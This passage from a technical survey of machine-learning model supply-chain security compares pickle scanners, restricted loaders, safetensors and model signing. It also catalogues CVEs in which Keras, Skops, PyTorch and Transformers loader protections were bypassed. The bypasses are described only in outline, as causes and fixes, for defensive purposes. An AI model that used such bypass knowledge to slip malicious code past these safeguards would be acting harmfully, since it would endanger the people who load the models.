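| Benign families flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Benign families cleared | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Labelled families without a verdict | 68 | 0 | 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 54% | 55% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decision coverage of the 135 labelled families | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Decision coverage of all 145 families | 46.2% | 93.1% | 75.9% |

ModelScan made no errors, but it reached a verdict on only 67 families. It left 68 labelled families undecided, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. The limit of 60 seconds per file does not explain this, since 95% of ModelScan's runs finished in about 16 seconds or less.

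The other two scanners' recall figures are less impressive than they look because both scanners also flagged most of the benign families they assessed. Fickling flagged all 110 labelled families on which it reached a verdict, so it did not separate malicious files from benign ones. ModelAudit did only slightly better, raising false alarms on 60 of the 65 benign families.

Lan and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the benign files' use of custom serialization, which can run code when a file loads. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged that ability, but the researchers had labelled the files by whether they did harm. ModelAudit's results might suit a company that wants to keep out every file able to run unexpected code, but they would be nearly useless to one that wants to know which files are attacks.

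ModelScan's results depend heavily on how an admission gate treats files that ModelScan could not finish scanning. If the gate admits them, 48 of the 70 malicious families get in, whereas blocking them stops all 70 but also 20 benign families. With ModelAudit, the gate also stops all 70, but it blocks 60 benign families. On these files, ModelScan therefore works better than ModelAudit, even though it is considered incomplete, provided that the gate blocks files without a verdict.

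Adding more scanners helped very little. When the researchers counted a family as flagged if at least one scanner had flagged it, adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit left the totals at 70 malicious and 60 benign families. ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left undecided. This is weak evidence that they are a useful backup, because both scanners flag nearly everything and would have flagged most of those families whatever they contained.

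The researchers also changed the names and extensions of five malicious files and ran all three scanners on them again. The verdict stayed the same in all 15 comparisons. Because all the files in the study are synthetic, its percentages do not predict how a scanner will perform on models from a public hub.

### Tests on downloaded models

Kellas and colleagues assembled the most widely reused test set of real models to evaluate PickleBall, their restricted loader. The set has 252 benign models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic. In 2026, two other teams each reran scanners on it to compare them with the team's own system for monitoring a model as it runs.

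Ali and Case ran all four scanners and got these results:

| Scanner and version | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign files flagged, of 252 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 9 | 16 | 82% | 89% |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 5 | 16 | 83% | 94% |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 2 | 91 | 47% | 98% |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 82 | 252 | 1% | 2% |

ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 false alarms, all because they forbid `getattr`. ModelAudit missed fewer attacks but flagged more than a third of the benign models. It wrongly matched ordinary tables of weights to a known vulnerability, raised warnings based on version numbers, and flagged parameter names in TorchScript files as dangerous functions.

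Digregorio and colleagues used a slightly different version of the set. They found 253 benign models in the published files, one more than the original paper reports. They removed three malicious models that work only on Windows and reclassified one as benign because it contained no attack, which left 254 benign and 80 malicious models. On this version, ModelScan 0.8.7 missed 7 malicious models and flagged 16 benign ones, close to Ali and Case's result.

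The two teams got very different results with Fickling. Digregorio and colleagues report that version 0.1.7 missed none of the 80 malicious models and flagged 96 of the 254 benign ones. Ali and Case report that version 0.1.11 missed 82 of 84 malicious models and flagged every benign one.

The teams may have used Fickling in different ways. Ali and Case ran it as a static scanner, and attribute its errors to PyTorch archives that it could not parse and pickle instructions that made it crash. Digregorio and colleagues note that Fickling can also attach to Python's pickle library and block functions during loading, but they do not state which mode produced their figures. Their totals for Fickling match those for PyTorch's restricted loader, which suggests that they used the loading mode.

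Ali and Case's result is odd because a scanner that crashes on most files should give the same result for malicious and benign ones, yet Fickling appears to have been wrong about nearly all of both. Ali and Case may have counted a crash as a miss when the file was malicious and as a false alarm when it was benign. Elsewhere in the paper, Fickling flagged 33 of 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, so the 2% recall is not a fair measure of its ability to recognise dangerous functions.

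A third test supports that reading. Qin and colleagues combined 336 models derived from the PickleBall set with 715 others. Fickling reached a verdict on 98.9% of the models, missed 1.2% of the malicious ones it scanned and wrongly flagged 99.5% of the benign ones. Its narrow default allowlist explains the false alarms but cannot explain how a scanner would miss almost every attack.

PickleScan's results also vary. Qin and colleagues found that it missed no attacks but flagged 28.7% of the benign models, compared with about 6% in Ali and Case's test. Part of the difference must come from the models that Qin and colleagues added. Another likely cause is how each study treats PickleScan's middle category, which covers functions on neither of its lists. Qin and colleagues count a warning about an unknown function as a detection, while Ali and Case count functions missing from the list of dangerous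 ones among the reasons for PickleScan's misses. A detection rate therefore means little without the scanner's version, its mode and how the testers counted uncertain results.

### Which files count as malicious

The teams also disagree about what the PickleBall set contains. Digregorio and colleagues inspected the malicious models and decided that 21 of the remaining 80 posed no threat. Eighteen only print a message, using Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. One has a syntax error that stops it before it does anything. Another prepares malicious code but never runs it, and the last tries to run a script that is not in the dataset.

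Relabelling these 21 files changed the set to 275 benign and 59 malicious models, which changed the scanners' scores. Although ModelScan itself had not changed, its false alarms rose from 16 to 35 because it had flagged 19 of the 21 files. Its misses fell from 7 to 5 because it had not flagged the other two.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that an attack has to affect the system, and that printing a message does not. This is reasonable for a study of what models do when they run. It also improves the results of their own tool, which missed exactly these 21 files under the original labels and none under the new ones. They publish both sets of results, so readers can judge the effect.

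For an admission gate, the original labels seem more useful. A file that uses `eval` to print a greeting could do something much worse if its author changed one line. Loading a trained model doesn't require printing a greeting, so users lose almost nothing if the gate blocks the file. The prepared code that never runs is a similar case. The file with the syntax error is harmless as it stands, but few organisations would want to admit a file containing a failed attack.

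Ali and Case kept the original labels even though their system also judges files by what they do. They counted 23 files labelled malicious that ran without harmful behaviour, including 16 that only print text and 4 that write files in unimportant places. Both teams agree that one further file, a copy of the language model RoBERTa, contains no attack and was labelled malicious by mistake.

### Judging how a file uses a function

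DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, tries to determine whether a file is harmful by examining how it uses each function. It first lets the normal framework, such as PyTorch, find the pickle instructions inside the model file, which avoids many of the mismatches between scanner and framework described in the previous section. Before any of these instructions run, DITTO takes over and traces them with placeholders, as a parser does. It marks as sensitive any step that would import or call a function outside PyTorch's list of safe ones.

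A complete record averages about 3,000 steps, most of them routine. DITTO traces back from each sensitive step to the steps it depends on and discards the rest, which leaves about 400. A large language model then assesses whether these look like normal model loading or an attack. In one YOLO model, for example, the record shows that `getattr` only retrieves the function that runs the model's object detector. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged this model, but DITTO cleared it.

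DITTO reached a verdict on all 1,051 models in the combined test set, 959 benign and 92 malicious, and missed no attacks. It averaged seven false alarms per run over three runs, or 0.7% of the benign models. It took about 4 seconds per model, compared with roughly 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. The researchers built both the scanner and the test set, and the set contains only attacks they knew about, so performance on new attacks could well be worse.

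DITTO's results also depend on the language model it uses, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The 24 misses were mostly demonstrations that print a message or otherwise do no real damage, so GPT-4.1-nano's classifications in effect match Digregorio and colleagues' position in the dispute over labels.

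In 7 of the 20 false alarms over the three runs, the default model's output also contradicted itself, describing the file's behaviour as normal and then labelling the file likely malicious. DITTO lists the sensitive steps with its verdict, so a reviewer can catch such mistakes. The older scanners mostly give less help. PickleScan and ModelScan report that a file imports `getattr` but don't show what the file does with it.

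### TensorFlow operations

Function names are even less informative in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, where the danger comes from operations in the model's graph. Ali and Case tested four published attacks that use such operations. PickleScan and Fickling do not support the format. ModelScan flagged two of the attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both scanners gave identical warnings on benign models containing the same operations. ModelAudit flagged operations that ordinary models use to save and restore their weights. Ali and Case did not credit either scanner with these detections.

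Nabeel and Starov propose a second check for models that have passed an ordinary scan. A tool extracts the model's graph and gives it to a language model, which uses each operation's name and inputs to find operations that can read or write files or use the network. The language model then looks for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading one of its files and sending data to another computer. Finally, it judges whether the sequence is malicious and explains why.

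This makes sense because a chain of operations that ends with private data leaving the machine has few innocent explanations, so it is stronger evidence than a single file operation. But Nabeel and Starov give no accuracy figures, so we can't tell from their work how many attacks the method would miss or how many normal models it would flag. Ali and Case cite a simpler proposal by Zhu and colleagues, to inspect the file paths and network addresses that the operations use. A scanner could then treat an unknown server's address as suspicious without judging intent.

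### Why most alerts are wrong

Malicious files make up a quarter of the PickleBall set but a tiny share of a public hub, so an alert on a hub is much less likely to be correct. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from their survey of public hubs. Together the scanners flagged 565 models. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed that 8 of them, about 1.4%, were malicious.

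The scanners had not performed especially badly. They flagged 557 of the 9,992 other models, a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%. The general relationship is:

Precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If scanners with the same 5.6% false-alarm rate caught every malicious file in the PickleBall set, they would raise 84 correct alerts and about 14 false ones, for a precision of 86%. On the 10,000 hub models, where fewer than one in a thousand is known to be malicious, the same scanners have a precision of 1.4%.

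Half the alerts would be right only if the scanners raised no more than 8 false alarms among the 9,992 models, a rate of 0.08%. Even DITTO's 0.7% rate would produce about 70 false alarms if it held for this collection, and roughly nine out of ten alerts would still be wrong. There may also be more than 8 malicious models, because the researchers did not manually inspect the models that no scanner flagged.

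The burden of false alarms depends on how many models someone has to check. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks. At a 5.6% false-alarm rate, that many models would produce about 5,900 false alarms, or 140 a day. A company that reviews 50 new models a year would get about three, which a security team could easily investigate. The same scanner can therefore be reasonable for a company's admission gate but produce an unmanageable number of alerts for a hub that has no good way to sort them.

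### Scanning on model hubs

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024), an early large study of hub scanning, examined 22,834 model files from 4,023 popular Hugging Face repositories. It classed 59% of the files as using unsafe formats and found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of those, though these figures need careful reading.

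Those missed files were not necessarily attacks. The researchers counted a file as unsafe if its format could carry code, and more than half of the missed files were in NumPy's array format or ONNX. Plain NumPy arrays contain no pickle instructions, and the researchers' ONNX demonstration worked only if the user deliberately ran code stored in the file. The 38% figure therefore measures how many formats the scanner covered and shows little about how well it detected malicious models.

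Casey and colleagues also looked for actual attacks by recording what 12,973 model files did as they loaded. Their tool flagged 86 files, of which 14 were malicious. Nine of these opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer. All 72 false alarms came from files that briefly opened a network connection to the same machine that was loading them.

Hugging Face has since added more scanners. Digregorio and colleagues list the antivirus program ClamAV, a check of the functions that pickle files import, ModelScan, and a scanner from the security company JFrog. Hugging Face also announced in October 2025 that it would use VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs.

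Qin and colleagues examined the results for popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, 9.3% contained pickle-based models. That is far below the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, but the earlier figure included older repositories, so the two don't measure the same thing. The newer repositories contained 9,544 pickle-based files, with these results from Hugging Face's pickle scan:

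| Result shown | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7% |

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them benign. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`. The researchers also inspected the 685 files without a result and found no attacks. One of those files came from an IBM repository with 2.6 million downloads a month.

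The "caution" label leaves users to work out whether a file is dangerous. Kellas and colleagues describe a language-analysis model, downloaded more than a million times, that triggered a warning about suspicious imports. To establish that it was harmless, they had to review the file's operations and then read the source code of the library that created the file. Few people who download a model will do that, especially when almost a third of pickle files carry the same label.

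Hugging Face also misses some real attacks. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models on the site in spring 2026. When they checked, Hugging Face had fully flagged six of them and partly flagged another. They also ran the open-source scanners on the same models. ModelScan detected 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38.

Most of the 41 look like demonstrations by security researchers, and 35 had no recorded downloads. At least one was a working attack that gave a remote server control of the victim's computer. It stayed on the site for three days and reached 108 downloads without any of Hugging Face's scanners flagging it. Hugging Face removed that model after Ali and Case reported it, but 29 of the 41 were still available in September 2026.

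## Safe formats and restricted loaders

A static scanner looks for a few harmful files among many harmless ones. An organisation can instead make loading itself safe, so that it doesn't have to know which files are malicious. It can accept only formats that cannot call functions, or it can keep a format such as pickle and use a restricted loader, a loading function that blocks operations outside a permitted set.

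### What safetensors guarantees

Loading a safetensors file, even one from an attacker, produces only named arrays of numbers and some text metadata, because the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. A denylist can't guarantee this. The guarantee assumes that the program reading the file handles malformed input correctly, which Ollama failed to do with GGUF.

According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), which builds on safetensors, the format also lets a program load some of the arrays without reading the whole file, and many leading language models now come in safetensors by default.

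Software cannot run a model from its arrays alone, because it also needs to know which layers the model has and what each one computes. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, call a format self-contained if a single loading call can restore the whole model from it. By that definition, safetensors is not self-contained. For a common architecture, the missing code comes from a library the user already has, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, which reads the model's configuration file and picks the matching class. For a new architecture, the model's author has to supply the code. In their later work on monitoring models, Digregorio and colleagues call weights-only sharing "trust-shifting", because users must still get architectures, custom layers, preprocessing code and dependencies elsewhere.

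### Safe weights in a repository with custom code

DeepSeek-R1, a popular reasoning model, shows that a model released in a safe format can still come with code that runs when it is loaded. Kellas and colleagues list it among the large models released as safetensors, but its repository also includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses this repository to show how custom code runs. When a user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads the repository's code and runs it with the user's privileges.

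Nothing suggests that DeepSeek's code is harmful. But an attacker could copy such a repository, add a few malicious lines to the Python file and publish the result as an improved version. A scanner that examined only the weights would find no problem, because the attacker wouldn't have changed them.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They identified custom code partly by file name, so some of these models may load without it. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than a hundred a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released major models. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code.

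The researchers ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they collected. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, which is unsurprising because these tools mainly examine model files. General tools for checking source code did raise alerts, but mostly about poor programming. Bandit, one of these tools, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than three-quarters of its findings were about the use of `assert` statements, a minor matter. The study therefore shows how much code runs without a suitable check, but not how much of it is malicious.

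It also shows that developers misunderstand the option. Across about 600 online discussions, many users thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read metadata.

### PyTorch's `weights_only` setting

PyTorch's restricted loader, enabled by the `weights_only` setting, still reads pickle files. Each time a file refers to a callable, the loader checks the name against an allowlist, which covers basic Python values and the functions that rebuild weight arrays. If the name isn't there, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6. Users can add names to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe.

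Kellas and colleagues compared the allowlist with the callables in the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they had traced. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, the loader would reject at least one model. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The rejected models used 36 different forbidden callables, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

Some library developers deal with this by switching the protection off. Flair, a language-analysis library, does so inside its own loading function, so a user who follows Flair's instructions loads models with ordinary pickle without seeing the setting.

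In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The cause was an old tar-based file format that PyTorch could load only in the unsafe way. According to a developer's comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), PyTorch loaded such files even with the setting on. Version 2.6.0 added a check that prevents this.

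### How PickleBall derives and enforces a policy

PyTorch uses one allowlist for every model. PickleBall, the research system that Kellas and colleagues built, instead works out a separate list for each library, from the library's source code. The reasoning is that a genuine model file needs only the callables that rebuild the library's own objects, while an attack has to bring in something else. PickleBall derives the list before it sees any model file:

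1. The user supplies the library's source code and names the class of model that the library loads. PickleBall puts this class in a queue.
2. PickleBall takes a class from the queue and reads its definition. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to two lists, allowed imports and allowed invocations. It then queues the classes of that function's arguments.
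3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the allowed imports only, and queues its subclasses and the classes of its attributes.
4. PickleBall repeats this until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

Suppose a library's `Model` class has one attribute, `weights`, of class `Tensor`. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name. PickleBall starts with `Model`, allows it as an import and queues `Tensor` for analysis. When it reaches `Tensor`, it allows `read_weights_to_tensor` as both an import and an invocation. The file name is plain text and adds no functions, so the policy is complete. It does not allow a model file to call `os.system`.

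PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module when a model is loaded. If the file imports a callable that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a stub, an inert object that raises a security error when anything calls or accesses it. Many models contain leftover training records that refer to unexpected classes. Stubs let these models load as long as nothing uses the records. PickleBall also prevents a file from renaming one callable to pass as another.

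### PickleBall and `weights_only` in the same test

Kellas and colleagues tested both loaders on the PickleBall set. Each blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall rejected 51 of the 252 benign ones, or 20.2%, and `weights_only` rejected 95, or nearly 38%. The failures came from only a few of the 16 libraries in the test:

| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
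|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PyTorch's built-in `weights_only` setting loaded every model from most libraries, so PickleBall added nothing there. The setting loaded no models from four libraries. Among these, PickleBall loaded nearly all the Flair models but less than a third of the YOLOv11 ones. The overall rejection rates depend heavily on how many YOLO models the set contains. If each library counts equally, the average rates fall to 25% for `weights_only` and 12% for PickleBall.

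The comparison is slightly unfair to PickleBall because its models had to load and then produce the same result as under ordinary pickle, while the other loader only had to load them. The two MeloTTS models failed because the library opened a second pickle file while the model was running.

Most of the other failures have mundane causes. Some YOLO files refer to a class as `models.common.Conv`, while the policy lists it under its full name, `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. In other cases, a program added attributes to the model after creating it, so the class definition did not mention them. Better analysis could probably fix many of these failures, but the researchers already had to edit some libraries' source code by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

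Deriving a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. That delay is relative to the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the compiled version that Python normally uses, so the delay may be higher in everyday use.

PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models warrants some caution, because none of those models was designed to evade it. The policies are also much broader than the models require. Models from the Sentence Transformers library used 5 imports and 2 invocations, while their policy allowed 1,087 imports and 61 invocations. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to cause harm. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

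### Flaws in loaders advertised as safe

Qin and colleagues distinguish data-based formats, which limit a file to a fixed structure of data, from code-based ones such as pickle. A data-based format isn't necessarily safe. Digregorio and colleagues tested this with Keras and Skops, which both use JSON, a plain-text data format, to describe models and were advertised as able to load complete models securely.

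In Keras, `safe_mode` blocks the Python code stored in Lambda layers. It has been available since version 2.13 and is on by default. Hugging Face introduced Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, in 2022. Before loading a file, Skops lists any types that are not already trusted, and the user must approve them.

By reading the source code, the researchers found six flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code:

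| Flaw | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | The configuration could name almost any Python function as a layer, and Keras would import it | Version 3.9 allows imports only from trusted modules |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A file could misuse Keras's own internal functions, including one that switches safe mode off | Keras accepts only certain kinds of object and blocks some internal functions |
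| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` for the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies the same limits to that format |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Skops checked an object's stated class but not which of its attributes the file used | Version 0.12.0 checks both |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked one function name and then called a different function | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
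| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | When creating a model's documentation page, Skops switched to joblib for files that were not ZIP archives | Version 0.13.0 asks for explicit permission |

In both libraries, the JSON file specifies which Python code the loader imports and calls, so it has much the same power as a pickle file. Safety depends on how strictly the loader limits that code, which is hard to get right. The researchers bypassed the allowlist in the first Keras fix by using functions from the modules it permitted.

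Google's security team initially declined to fix the HDF5 flaw, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw themselves.

These results don't show that safetensors is unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues left it out because it is a third-party library that the frameworks' documentation did not recommend, and they suggest studying it in later work. Their argument that a model's expressive power creates the risk supports using safetensors, which can express very little.

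### How Hugging Face labelled the same files

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six demonstration attacks, undisguised, several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded ordinary Keras models, with and without Lambda layers, for comparison.

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 attack | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
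| CVE-2025-9906 attack | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| CVE-2025-9905 attack | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| CVE-2025-54413 attack | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| CVE-2025-54412 attack | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| CVE-2025-54886 attack | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, either Keras format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
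| No Lambda layer, either Keras format | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The two "Safe" labels on working attacks are the worst result. No scanner on the site supported Skops files, but Hugging Face's final label didn't show this. Protect AI also flagged the harmless `.keras` Lambda file and passed the malicious one.

ClamAV and PickleScan flagged none of the files. The CVE-2025-54886 attack file was a pickle, but PickleScan reported that it was "not a pickle" because its name ended in `.skops`. When the researchers changed the extension to `.pkl`, PickleScan flagged it.

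### What practitioners believe

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed machine-learning practitioners without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 respondents, 53 had loaded or shared models. These 53 rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running four short loading scripts.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
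| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

Four of the eight people who still worried about Keras's safe mode were security specialists. Hub scanning had a similar effect, and 39 of the 53 said it would make them more comfortable. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. But the change in answers was large and came from the same people looking at nearly identical scripts.

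Respondents gained more confidence from `safe_mode` than from PyTorch's `weights_only`, even though `weights_only` permits far less. The researchers suggest that the name "safe mode" may partly explain this. Respondents may also have seen a risk in having to get the model's definition separately, which would be a sensible concern.

### Loader flaws and defaults in 2026

Researchers have kept finding flaws of this kind. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) disclosed that a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory in PyTorch's `weights_only` loader and might run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* attributes this to the loader applying dictionary instructions to objects that weren't dictionaries and not checking whether an array's declared size matched the data in the file. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both mistakes, the second of which is similar to the one in Ollama.

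Keras's safe mode has failed to cover some features. For example, Keras can wrap a PyTorch module as a layer, and a file containing such a layer could run code when it loaded (CVE-2025-49655). The original fix made safe mode refuse these layers. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for coding agents, describes another fix that accepts them but admits only genuine neural-network classes. The developers' test rejected this fix because it checked for a particular error message. A better test planted code in the file and checked whether the code ran.

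OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes another Keras layer that loaded a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the model file even with safe mode on, so an attacker's code could run when the model answered a request. In July, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026) reported that some Keras functions, such as the one that copies a model, left `safe_mode` unset, which Keras treated as off. The security company Corgea identifies 3.15.0 as the first fixed version.

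Several flaws affected `trust_remote_code`, which is supposed to block a repository's code when set to false:

- In Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, one field in a model's configuration file could run code if the user had also installed a package called `kernels`. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* dates the fix, version 5.3.0, to 4 March 2026.
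- For a model type called LightGlue, Transformers 5.2.0 took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file, which overrode the user's choice, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*.
- vLLM, a program for serving language models, ran code from repositories during loading until version 0.14.0, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* records. Two of its model files also had the option permanently set to true until version 0.18.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*.
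- Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could download and store a repository's code before asking for consent. The vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC notes that the code still did not run without permission, so this is a milder problem.

The security company ZeroPath also describes two similar flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. In one, the check was in the function that downloads the code instead of where the code loads.

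### Do safe formats make scanning unnecessary?

A safetensors file contains no function names, so nobody has to decide whether `getattr` is suspicious, and the false alarms that overwhelm pickle scanners disappear. An organisation that accepts only this format is also protected from new pickle attacks without waiting for a denylist update.

A model artifact usually contains more than its weights. The Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found could be exploited with only a configuration file, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented an attack. Pickle files can also accompany safe ones. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file recording the training settings. An organisation that wants to convert one of the many pickle-only models to safetensors also has to load the pickle version at least once.

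The claim therefore holds for weights but not for whole repositories. A company could reasonably stop scanning weights for dangerous functions if it accepts only safetensors, uses architectures already built into an up-to-date library and refuses custom code. It should still check each file's structure and confirm that no pickle or Python files came with it. Fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, so this policy excludes few models, but those may include the new architectures that a research team most wants to try. Someone has to review the source code for those architectures, since model-file scanners don't.

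### What a posture tool could check

A posture tool could enforce much of this without loading a model. It could identify every file's format from its contents and report pickle copies stored beside safetensors weights. It could also report Python files and any `auto_map` entry in a model's configuration, since such an entry can point the loader to code in the repository.

Loader settings are harder to check. A tool can search an organisation's code for `weights_only=False`, `safe_mode=False` and `trust_remote_code=True`. It also has to account for each version's defaults, because a call to PyTorch's `torch.load` that doesn't set `weights_only` is restricted in version 2.6 but not in 2.5. The search should include installed libraries, since Flair turns the protection off in its own code.

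Framework versions are the easiest to check and may matter most. These are the oldest versions outside the affected ranges given above:

| Software | Protection | Version |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `weights_only` | 2.10.0 |
| Keras | `safe_mode` | 3.15.0 |
| Skops | Approval of untrusted types | 0.13.0 |
| Transformers | `trust_remote_code` | Later than 5.8.1 |
| vLLM | `trust_remote_code` | 0.18.0 |

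Many organisations are probably running older versions of machine-learning libraries. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 fixed CVE-2025-1550. The new version was downloaded most, but the next two most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. A press article reposted on longform.social reported that Transformers versions with the configuration-file flaw still made up about a quarter of weekly installations after the flaw was disclosed.

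Comparing versions with a vulnerability database isn't enough, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In January 2025, the Keras developers quietly fixed an unsafe way of loading NumPy weights. The Transformers fix came out in March 2026, but Underhill (2026) reported the researchers' disclosure only on 5 June, in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*. A tool that also flagged frameworks several releases behind could have warned users during those three months.

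## Validating where a model came from

Safe formats and restricted loaders apply the same rules to every file, whoever made it. Provenance validation adds information about the model's maker and history. This matters most when an organisation has to run someone else's code, for example to load a new architecture, because it then at least needs to know whose code it is.

### Four properties and the attacks they rule out

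People often use "provenance" to mean four properties that can hold or fail separately. *Integrity* means that the bytes are unchanged. *Authenticity* means that a named party vouched for them. *Provenance* in the strict sense means that the record of how the model was made, and from what, is true. *Lineage* is the part of that record about other models, such as the base model that was fine-tuned or compressed.

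| Property | Usual evidence | Attack it rules out | Attack that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A hash from a trusted source | Someone alters the file in storage or on the way | Someone replaces the file and the hash together |
| Authenticity | A signature from an expected party | A stranger publishes a file in the publisher's name | The publisher, or a thief with its signing account, signs a malicious file |
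| Provenance | A signed record from the system that built the model | Someone substitutes a model built from other code or data | The recorded code or data is itself malicious |
| Lineage | A signed record of each step, or a repeat of the step | Someone passes off an altered model as a version of a known one | The known model was already malicious |

Most of this evidence depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. A tool computes the digest of the downloaded copy and compares it with the recorded digest of the original. If the digests differ, so do the files. A match is only as trustworthy as the recorded digest, because an attacker who controls a download page can change both the file and the digest shown beside it.

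### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of OpenSSF's model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the tool's signature format as a standard two months later. Publishers can use it with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, signing works as follows:

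1. The tool computes a digest of every file in the model's folder and lists the files and digests in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the temporary key, so one signature covers every listed file.
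4. Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log. Publishers can search the log for signatures made in their name that they don't recognise.
5. The tool saves the signature, the certificate and the proof of the log entry in a separate file, called a Sigstore bundle, which travels with the model.

In the bundle described by *Sentry* (2025), a study of authenticating machine-learning files, a statement lists the files and their digests. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and the bundle contains the envelope and the material needed to verify them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists three alternatives to the Sigstore login: a bare key, a self-signed certificate, and a certificate from a public or private authority.

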